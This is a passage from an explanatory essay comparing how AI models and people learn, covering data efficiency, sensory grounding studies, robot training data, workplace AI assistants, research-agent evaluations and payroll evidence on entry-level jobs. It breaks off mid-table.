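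A small amount of preparation can help models too. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 160 million tokens of abstract patterns, whose simple rules it had to work out, before training it on language. It then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Preparing it with ten times as much ordinary web text helped less. This supports the idea that a learner can start with useful habits instead of facts, but the gain is tiny next to the several-hundred-thousand-fold gap between models and people.

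Patel's best objection to the evolutionary explanation concerns models that have finished pretraining. Even if pretraining only makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should then learn new skills with little training, as an educated adult does. Instead, he says, developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill, and the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at every practice task. The essay responds that a trained model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its context window. Both points are right, because the model learns quickly within a session and slowly when training changes its weights. The head start from pretraining helps mainly with learning within a session.

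### Richer senses

The byte count suggests that people need few words because they also learn from what they see and hear. A child who already knows what a horse looks like only has to learn what it is called.

Byrnes guesses that vision accounts for more than 99% of the data that reach the brain. People born blind get none of that data, yet they are as intelligent as sighted people. So are many people who are both deaf and blind, such as Helen Keller, whom Turing cited. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in fewer words than the 200 million in his estimate.

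This is strong evidence against the idea that people learn efficiently because they take in so much sensory data. If that were the reason, losing almost all of the data should make learning much harder. The evidence is weaker against the idea that people need some contact with the world, since a deaf and blind child still touches things, moves around and gets responses from other people.

### Choosing what to learn from

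Children also influence what they learn. A child who does not understand something can ask about it, look again or experiment, none of which a model in pretraining can do. Dupoux and colleagues write that systems that learn only from observation have no built-in way to decide what data they need next.

Many BabyLM entrants have tried to imitate a school curriculum by ordering the text from easy to hard, for example by sentence length, but Bazin and colleagues report that this brought no consistent improvement. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that using more of the speech adults address to children did not consistently help either in English, French or German. Methods that respond to the model's own progress have had a larger effect. For example, the winning entry in the 10-million-word category in 2025 trained the model more on words it still predicted poorly. Matching exercises to a learner's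 current progress seems to help more than choosing ones that are easy for beginners in general.

In 2025 the competition also tried a more direct version, in which a larger model corrected the text that the small one wrote. Some entries beat the organisers' own model, but scores were generally lower than in the ordinary 100-million-word category. Even constant correction may not replace a learner's own questions, because the teacher still decides what to correct.

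Curiosity is another way to choose what to learn from. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, so programs that explore at random learn almost nothing. Agent57, a program that rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on this game and 56 others. Curiosity helps a program find something worth learning, but this result does not show that the program can learn from as little play as a person needs.

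### A better way of learning

Before concluding that the brain has a better learning method, one has to allow for its size, because larger networks need less data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula to the prediction error $L$ of language models:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that no model can avoid, and $A$, $B$, α and β are constants. Suppose a developer has divided the computation between $N$ and $D$ in the best way, and then makes the network infinitely large. The middle term disappears, so the model can reach the same error with less data. The saving is

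$$\frac{D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{after}}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the published values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the model needs about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to a factor of ten. Even an infinitely large model would need about 4.7 trillion tokens to match one trained on 40 trillion, and that is still 35,000 times what a 12-year-old has heard. The formula describes current models and training methods, so it cannot be used to predict how a different method would behave at the size of a brain. But it shows that making today's models bigger will not bring their data needs down to a person's.

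Programs can already learn some things from a human amount of experience. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari video games, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15. It builds a model of each game to simulate moves, and it trains repeatedly on its past play. It did worst in games where points are rare and a player has to explore. In *Private Eye*, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

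So known methods can make a program much more sample-efficient, at least in a small world with clear rules, but they use more computation to do it. Whether this counts as efficiency depends on the definition. Patel notes that the earlier EfficientZero played dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. Byrnes does not think people do anything like this on that scale, because someone replaying a memory is usually not paying attention to anything else. He thinks the brain uses a method that nobody has discovered.

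*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that imagined practice, more use of each document, larger networks and better rewards can close most of the remaining gap. Some results on text support this. Training on the same data four times works almost as well as having four times as much data, and one method that writes new documents from related pairs of old ones recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of 20 times more data. But these savings are factors of four or ten, and nobody has combined them into a language model that learns as a child does from the same number of words. An undiscovered learning method may therefore still be part of the explanation.

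### The computation in a lifetime

People also seem to use less computation than models. In his reply to Patel's first essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. Spread over 30 years, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. He expected developers to start training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, more than 3,000 times his estimate for a human lifetime.

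Suppose someone found a method that learned as efficiently as the best people and used no more computation than a brain. Developers could immediately use thousands of lifetimes' worth of computation on a single system, without waiting for better chips, and Greenblatt thinks the result would be vastly more capable than any person. He infers that if AI does not make such a jump, models must either keep learning less efficiently than people or match them only by using more computation for each piece of experience.

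EfficientZero's imagined games fit the second possibility. The estimate is rough, since nobody knows how many operations a brain performs or whether they are comparable to a computer's. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human abilities from scratch, while *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the requirement at least a thousand times higher.

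Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research fully before it can learn on the job from as little experience as the best people need. Like Kokotajlo, he thinks that practice tasks and lessons shared by every copy of a model can make up for needing more experience. He adds that developers can use more computation where feedback is scarce.

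## Whether text can replace senses and a body

Someone born blind or deaf still has other senses to learn from, but a model trained only on text has none. How much this matters depends on the task. A nurse's understanding of the word "clammy" is a concept, her judgment that a cup is about to fall off a table is a physical prediction, and her ability to slide a needle into a vein is a bodily skill. People write a lot about what things are like, much less about exactly how they move, and almost nothing about the commands their muscles receive.

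### Rating flowers, justice and kicks

Harnad and the octopus argument imply that a model without senses cannot know what "clammy" means, but Chalmers, Mollo and Millière deny that this follows from lacking senses. Psychologists can test a narrower claim by asking people and models to rate the same words.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, did this for about 4,442 English words. They took the human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people had rated words on general properties, such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine the thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the sensing of states inside one's own body,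 such as hunger.

The researchers then gave nearly the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on text and images. When asked how much they experienced things by smell or touch, the models said they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience things that way. The test therefore measures whether a model can predict how people would answer, and a model could pass it without experiencing anything.

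To compare the answers, the researchers ranked the words by the human ratings and again by the model's, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If no words are tied, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and opposite ones give −1. With five words, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

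The table shows some results for OpenAI's models. The figures for sight and legs, and GPT-3.5's for imagining, come from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How exciting it is | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| How concrete it is | 0.71 | 0.93 |
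| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with the feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Overall, the models agreed with people best on the general properties, less well on the senses and worst on movement. But people also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. GPT-4 agreed at least as well on all seven general scales, four of the six senses and two of the five parts of the body. No other model did for any sense or part of the body.

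The study's title therefore understates GPT-4's performance. GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with people's for touch (0.76) than for how exciting things are (0.64), although only touch counts as sensory. On a separate set of ratings about grasping objects, the correlation was 0.88.

The researchers suggest two reasons why models do worst on movement. People may describe their movements less often than what they see, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. More writing about movement would reduce only the first problem.

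### How much images help

Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the properties that people associate with sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%.

This fits the idea that training on images helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough to separate the causes. DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4 in the same study, which is some evidence against the idea.

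A model that has learned from images can still be poor at rating how much people experience things by sight. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on human ratings and measured whether it grouped words as people do, for example by treating two loud things as similar. Agreement with people on English words rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version trained on Dutch ratings also improved on English words, to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but this version improved on movement too.

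Ratings for a few thousand words cannot contain a lifetime of bodily experience, so the model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge and learned from the ratings how to use it. But a model trained on ratings presented as questions and answers was no better than the original on five of the eleven scales. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to fill in this kind of questionnaire.

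Two other problems affect all such tests. The training data of large models may include the published human ratings, which is one reason *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) relies on a much simpler method that predicts ratings from statistics of word use. Single words can also be ambiguous. For example, "bark" can mean a sound that people hear from a dog or the surface they touch on a tree, and a model's rating will differ from a person's if the two are based on different meanings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* addresses this by collecting ratings of ambiguous words in context.

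### What comes to mind first

Newer models are better at rating words, but their spontaneous associations are still unlike people's. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.89. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

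In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that each brought to mind. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social life, and word associations. For each noun, the researchers compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer. No model had an average correlation with people above 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

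The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned the senses about as often, but for different words. Their answers also resembled each other much more than they resembled people's, even though different companies had trained the models.

Part of this gap could come from translation, because the people responded to German nouns and the models to English versions. Translation is unlikely to explain most of it, since another such experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar result (0.33 for the best models, 0.91 for people). When the researchers sorted some of the answers by hand, the correlations hardly changed.

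So models have learned a lot about how people experience things, but they don't use it as people do unless asked. It's less clear how this affects their work. A model assisting a lawyer could have odd associations with "justice" and still draft a good contract. A model that rarely uses what it has learned about feelings might do worse when a frightened patient asks what an operation is like, but none of these experiments tested that.

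### What blind people know about colour

Colour is a good test of how much language can teach. Someone born blind can learn the shape of a banana by touch, but no other sense reveals that it is yellow. The philosopher John Locke thought people born blind could never truly understand colour. On a common version of this view, they can memorise facts such as that marigolds are yellow, but will not understand what explains them.

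Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found, in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, that blind participants knew, like sighted ones, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and understood why (National Eye Institute, 2021). They could also make inferences about the colours of new objects from the kind of thing they were. This requires more than a list of facts, because nobody could have told them the colour of an object they had never heard of. Barratt, who reviewed the experiment for the British Psychological Society, considers it almost certain that they learned this through language.

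Many blind people also know how colours relate to each other, for example that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) gives the example of associating red with heat and blue with cold. A sighted person could learn this from things like glowing embers, but many people born blind make very similar associations.

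Blind and sighted people's judgments don't match perfectly. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes earlier experiments that found other differences. In one, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. In another, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Perhaps people often mention how big elephants are but rarely compare bears with cows.

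*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found a similar pattern when blind and sighted people acted out words and listed the features of things. The two groups shared a lot of knowledge but differed in details that depend on experience, especially for animals. Blind participants gestured as often as sighted ones for objects that people handle, and people in either group might begin "banana" by pretending to peel one.

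Models can learn about colour from their training data too. According to *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, GPT-4's ratings of how well colours go with different concepts correlate strongly with people's, though GPT-4 had also learned from images. In experiments that Stanford GSB describes, more than 500 men with normal vision and more than 150 colour-blind men matched colours to words, and the older GPT-3.5 answered the same questions over 100 times. The two groups of men gave similar answers, but GPT-3.5's often differed from theirs. Colour-blind men still see some colours, so this comparison doesn't isolate what language can teach.

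Blind people's knowledge of colour is strong evidence that someone can learn the structure of a sense from words. It is weaker evidence about a learner with no senses, because a blind child has a body, knows from touch that a surface can have properties, and has other people to talk to. She also learns from far fewer words than a model does.

Knowing about colour is also different from seeing it. A blind nurse can know that blue lips are a sign of too little oxygen, but she needs a colleague or an instrument to find out whether a patient's lips are blue. A model that learned from text could get the same information from a camera, if it can interpret the image. In many jobs, good sensors may matter more while a system is working than while it is learning.

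### Predicting what happens next

Text also contains a lot of physics. People often write that glasses break when they fall, and textbooks explain why. But to predict what will happen in a particular room, a model has to combine these rules with details that written descriptions usually leave out.

Suppose a patient has left a cup near the edge of a table. An ordinary round cup with a base 8 centimetres wide tips over when more than 4 centimetres of the base hang over the edge. A model can learn this rule from one sentence, but to apply it, the model has to see whether the overhang is 3.5 or 4.5 centimetres. A bedsheet or a coil of tubing is harder to predict, because no short rule describes how it will fold when someone pulls one end. Video can help because it shows many sheets folding in ways that nobody would bother to describe.

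Tests can easily overestimate how well a model understands physical events it sees. If a test shows a picture of a glass rolling off a table and asks whether the glass will break, the model can answer yes from the words alone. A better test asks the same question about two nearly identical scenes with different outcomes, so the model has to use the pictures to get both right. Researchers can also show a model a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen, and measure which it predicts less accurately. Psychologists run similar tests on infants by measuring how long they look at each event.

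For many jobs, a model also has to understand what people's hands are doing. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's data science centre, describes a test of models on videos of people recovering from strokes. It notes that even sophisticated models can struggle to describe how a hand moves and what it does with an object. A therapist needs this information because a patient who grips a cup has made more progress than one who pushes it along the table, but both could fit the caption "a person moves a cup".

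The same newsletter describes a method by Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and others for correcting a world model's physical predictions during use. A robot that has practised for millions of steps in one place may later encounter different lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. If it lifts a light box with the force it learned for a heavy one, the box will rise faster than the robot's world model predicted. The method lets the world model respond to such mismatches during planning, instead of relying entirely on what it learned beforehand. LeCun expects machines to learn mostly by watching, but this work implies that they also need to learn from what happens when they act.

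### Where robots get their data

A robot that can predict how a towel will fold still has to fold it. To learn this by imitation, it needs recordings of what the robot sensed and what it did. At each moment $t$, a recording contains the camera images $o_t$, the positions of the robot's joints $q_t$ and the command sent to its motors $a_t$. If $\ell$ is an instruction such as "fold the towel", training maximises

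$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q_t, \ell)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the robot's rule for choosing actions and θ stands for its weights. This is the formula for pretraining a language model, with motor commands in place of tokens. The difference is in the supply of data. People wrote most of the text on the internet for their own reasons, and developers collected it afterwards. Hardly anyone records motor commands except to control or train a robot.

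The most direct way to get such recordings is *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while software records every command. The recordings fit the robot exactly, because the robot carried out the movements. But each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time, and operators often can't feel what the robot is touching.

If a company employed 100 operators for 2,000 hours each a year, they would produce 200,000 hours of recordings annually, about two and a half times the hours a 16-year-old has spent awake. That would be plenty for a machine that learned as efficiently as a teenager, but current methods are less efficient, and a robot with a different hand may not be able to use all the recordings.

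Video of people at work is much cheaper and covers nearly every manual job. But it contains no motor commands and doesn't show how hard a hand is squeezing. The robot also has to work out how to get the same result with its own body, which is the retargeting problem Dupoux and colleagues describe for the toddler. If software can't reliably identify what a hand in a video is doing, it can't extract good training examples.

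In a simulator, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, and they break nothing when they fall. Training this way works best when the simulator gets the relevant physics right. Walking on hard ground is easier to simulate than handling cloth, liquids or skin, where small errors in friction or stiffness change the result. Sutton's objection that simulators leave things out is therefore strongest for soft materials. Developers often vary properties such as friction and stiffness at random during training, so that the robot learns movements that work in a range of conditions.

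Robots can also improve through practice in the real world. A robot tries to pick up a cup, a person or a program judges whether it succeeded, and training makes successful actions more likely. The robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which a recording of a flawless demonstration doesn't show. But someone may have to put the cup back after each attempt, and failures can damage the robot. A hospital could not allow any failures in tasks such as turning a patient in bed.

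Training on text reduces the amount of robot data a model needs. Xu and colleagues mention RT-2, a Google model that turns images and language into actions. Such a model first learns from text and images on the web and then from robot recordings, so it may recognise a stapler that no robot in the recordings touched. It still needs robot data to learn how to close its fingers around one, because text and pictures can teach a robot much less about how to pick things up than about what to pick up.

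Success rates for robots can mislead. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, because ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. If a robot succeeds at 95% of its grasps and a task takes ten of them, it will finish the task without an error only about 60% of the time. A high success rate with familiar objects in the room where the robot trained is also weak evidence of how well it will do in someone else's kitchen.

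### Novices in a laboratory

Another way to study the limits of text is to test how much a model's advice helps people do manual tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

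Only 4 of the 77 people who had language models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who did not (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by 2.6. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.62.

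The trial is only indirect evidence about the models' hands-on skill because they only advised people, who already had eyes, hands and years of practice using them. Participants could also fail for reasons unrelated to dexterity. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, but it was one of the easier tasks, and 55% of the people without models managed it. Newer models might also give better advice. To test the models' own skill, researchers would have to let them perform the same tasks by controlling a robot.

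## What school and work add to competence

The beginners in the laboratory trial lacked a technician's training, which starts with lessons and continues through years of lab work. Developers have found ways to give a model something like the lessons, but the years of lab work are harder to replace.

### Lessons from a textbook

Karpathy compares the phases of a model's training to the contents of a textbook. Most of the book is explanation, like pretraining data. Worked problems show how an expert reaches the answer, like the demonstrations a model learns from during fine-tuning. Practice problems give the student a question and the final answer but usually not the steps, so she has to find a method that works, as a model does in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Karpathy (2025) wrote that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking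 a problem into intermediate calculations.

The comparison fits the materials better than the order in which learners use them. A pupil reads a chapter, studies an example, tries some problems and then starts the next chapter knowing what she got wrong. A model reads all the chapters before it attempts its first exercise. The order can matter for people. Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that trying mathematics problems before seeing a language model's answers helped students learn.

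The analogy also leaves out the teacher. Suppose a pupil works out 52 − 38 and writes 26. The answer key shows only that this is wrong. A teacher looks for a rule that would produce 26 and sees that the pupil may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. To check, she gives him 73 − 48. If he writes 35 instead of 25, she knows what to explain, and one explanation may correct all his later subtraction.

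Reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong check has no step that identifies the pupil's rule. The rule would become rarer because it often fails, but an attempt that used it on 57 − 23 would earn the full reward, since it gives the right answer there.

A user can give a model a teacher's explanation, but the explanation's effect normally ends with the session. Nobody has shown that a teacher who diagnoses misunderstandings would help a model's training as much as a pupil's learning. The disappointing BabyLM entries that learned from a larger model's corrections don't settle this question, because those corrections weren't aimed at a particular misunderstanding.

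### What a job teaches

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished *general* training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from *specific* training, which does so only at the firm that provides it. A nurse can calculate doses in any hospital, but knowing which doctor on her ward answers the phone at night is useless elsewhere. Becker argued that employers have little reason to pay for general training, because a worker can take it to a competitor. Workers therefore pay for it themselves, often by accepting low wages as trainees, while employers help to pay for specific training.

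In these terms, a developer sells a model with a huge amount of general training and almost no specific training. Patel claims that most of an employee's value comes from what they learn on the job, and much of that is specific.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how much time such knowledge saves in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It gave outside contractors a few programming tasks that the maintainers of its own code had already done. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents' success on these tasks fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. So a task that an agent can do and that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

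With so few tasks, the exact ratios mean little, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers. But claims that a model can do "two hours of human work" should be read with caution, because the time depends heavily on whether the human already knows the code.

Another economist, Kenneth Arrow, asked how workers acquire such knowledge. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), he argued that people learn by trying to solve problems, and that repeating the same problem soon teaches them less. His best-known example came from aircraft factories. If $N$ is the number of airframes of one type that a factory has built, the labour needed for the next is roughly

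$$\text{labour}(N) \propto N^{-1/3}$$

Each doubling of total output therefore cuts the labour per airframe by about 21%. If the first airframe takes 100,000 hours, the eighth takes 50,000 and the 64th takes 25,000. This curve describes a whole factory, so it reflects better tools and planning as well as workers' growing skill.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) measured how individual workers improved at answering technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. New agents solved about 1.8 problems an hour. Without help from AI, they reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months, nearly 40% more. By industry estimates, about 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, so many will leave before they become fully productive. Replacing one costs $10,000 to $20,000.

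### An assistant trained on past conversations

The same company introduced an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant's developer built it by fine-tuning GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the company's own customer conversations. The training data included whether each conversation solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the agent was one of the company's best. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

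The company could train only a few agents at a time to use the assistant, so people on the same team got it in different months. The researchers used these differences to estimate its effect with the equation

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,\text{AI}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of problems that agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ captures whatever affected everyone that month, such as the tax season, and $\alpha_i$ captures lasting differences between agents. $X_{it}$ stands for time in the job, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for everything else. $\text{AI}_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the assistant's effect.

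The data covered 5,172 agents and about three million chats. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Chats became shorter and agents handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction hardly changed. Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the result, but a small randomised pilot found an effect in the same direction.

The less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, solving about 30% more problems an hour. Agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 problems an hour. Those who had it from their first day took two months, and after five months they were solving more than three an hour. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

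The most likely explanation is that the assistant passed on some of what the best agents did. For example, good agents asked more questions before diagnosing the problem, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong one. They also knew how to calm angry customers. Much of this knowledge is tacit, but the agents demonstrated it thousands of times in recorded conversations, and the outcome labels helped the model identify which habits worked. The text of the chats supports this explanation, because after the assistant arrived, the weaker agents changed their wording more than the strong ones did and began to write more like them.

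Text can contain knowledge that experts could not describe, if it records them at work and their work consists of words. A chat log contains nearly everything the agent saw and did, while a nurse's notes leave out most of what happened at the bedside.

The researchers used software failures to test whether the agents had learned anything themselves. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they had it. Those who had used it for three months were faster even without it, at least if they had usually followed its suggestions. Failures were rare and did not happen at random, so these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that people can learn on the job from a model whose weights stay the same during a chat.

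Practice also affected how much the assistant helped. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common problems, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest. The savings were smaller for the most common problems because agents already knew how to handle them, and for the rarest because the model had too few examples to learn from. The assistant also saved more time on problems that were new to a particular agent than on those the agent had seen often.

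*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, had less encouraging results. The AI improved interactions with customers but did not solve more of their problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. A model may therefore learn how good agents talk more easily than how they find the cause of a problem.

Even the American result depended on conditions that few jobs meet. Thousands of people did nearly the same work, software recorded every word, and the company knew which conversations had succeeded. The work of Patel's biologist leaves no comparable record. People also had to reject most of the assistant's suggestions, so the study does not show how well it would have done alone.

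### From exam questions to paid projects

Models have done well on exams for years. They outperformed people on the American bar exam by 2023, and their score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. Newer tests use tasks that resemble what people do at work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of models on professional work, built for OpenAI. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, with tasks based on the work of professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025, nearly half of the best models' work was at least as good as the experts'. In December 2025, OpenAI put the figure at about 71% for GPT-5.2.

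OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it sells the models that it tests this way, but the test's design deserves more attention. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is and whom to ask for the files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context. On most working days nobody prepares that context, but an experienced employee already has much of it.

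*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), also from October 2025, had very different results. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gave AI agents whole projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That score is a year old, and developers have released several generations of better models since, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

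The freelancers were outsiders too, working from a brief for clients they might never have met, so a lack of on-the-job learning does not explain the low score. Their advantage was years of practice at their trade, including practice at spotting what is wrong with a drawing or a video. The 2.5% score shows how far the models' general skill still fell short on long projects in 2025, particularly when the product was not text.

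### Six days on a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that depends even more on judgment. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the result as if for the conference. This method, which the researchers call a *shadow evaluation*, prevents the agent from finding the answer online and provides a reviewer who has already spent months on the same problem.

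The first paper was about the personalities language models can adopt and how to control them. The second was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each paper, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments, and six days, including a one-day extension.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped with only one serious technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

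The agents started with sensible ideas, often close to the original authors' own, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried six measures of its own design. None worked, and it concluded that no signal inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their money.

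AI reviewers had pointed out to the agents many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and in about fifteen rounds of self-review the agents never got a recommendation to accept. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have questioned the data or the method. They gave serious and trivial criticisms similar weight.

The agents had the criticisms while they were still working, but they failed to act on the ones that mattered. A junior researcher who did this would need a supervisor to tell her which objection was fatal. Storing the reviews for the next project would help an agent only if it learned to recognize fatal objections. This suggests that better memory would not be enough, which fits Sutskever's view that forgetting is only part of the problem.

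Two papers are very little evidence, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, and a doctoral student might also have produced a poor paper in that time. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use newer models and more papers.

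### Fewer openings for beginners

If models can do what school teaches but not what experience adds, employers should need fewer beginners but still need experienced staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found this pattern in American payroll records, though they warn that it does not prove AI is the cause.

They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

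$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs but had not started dismissing more of them.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them. Young people's employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work. The researchers also rated occupations on codified knowledge, which schools and books can teach, and on tacit knowledge. They measured codified knowledge mainly by the formal education a job requires, and tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced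 workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge.

This is what we would expect if models were better at replacing schooling than experience, but the first half of the result is no longer statistically significant once the comparison accounts for the share of graduates in each occupation, while the second half still holds. Accounting for education also halves the main gap. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

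| What the estimate allows for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 percentage points |
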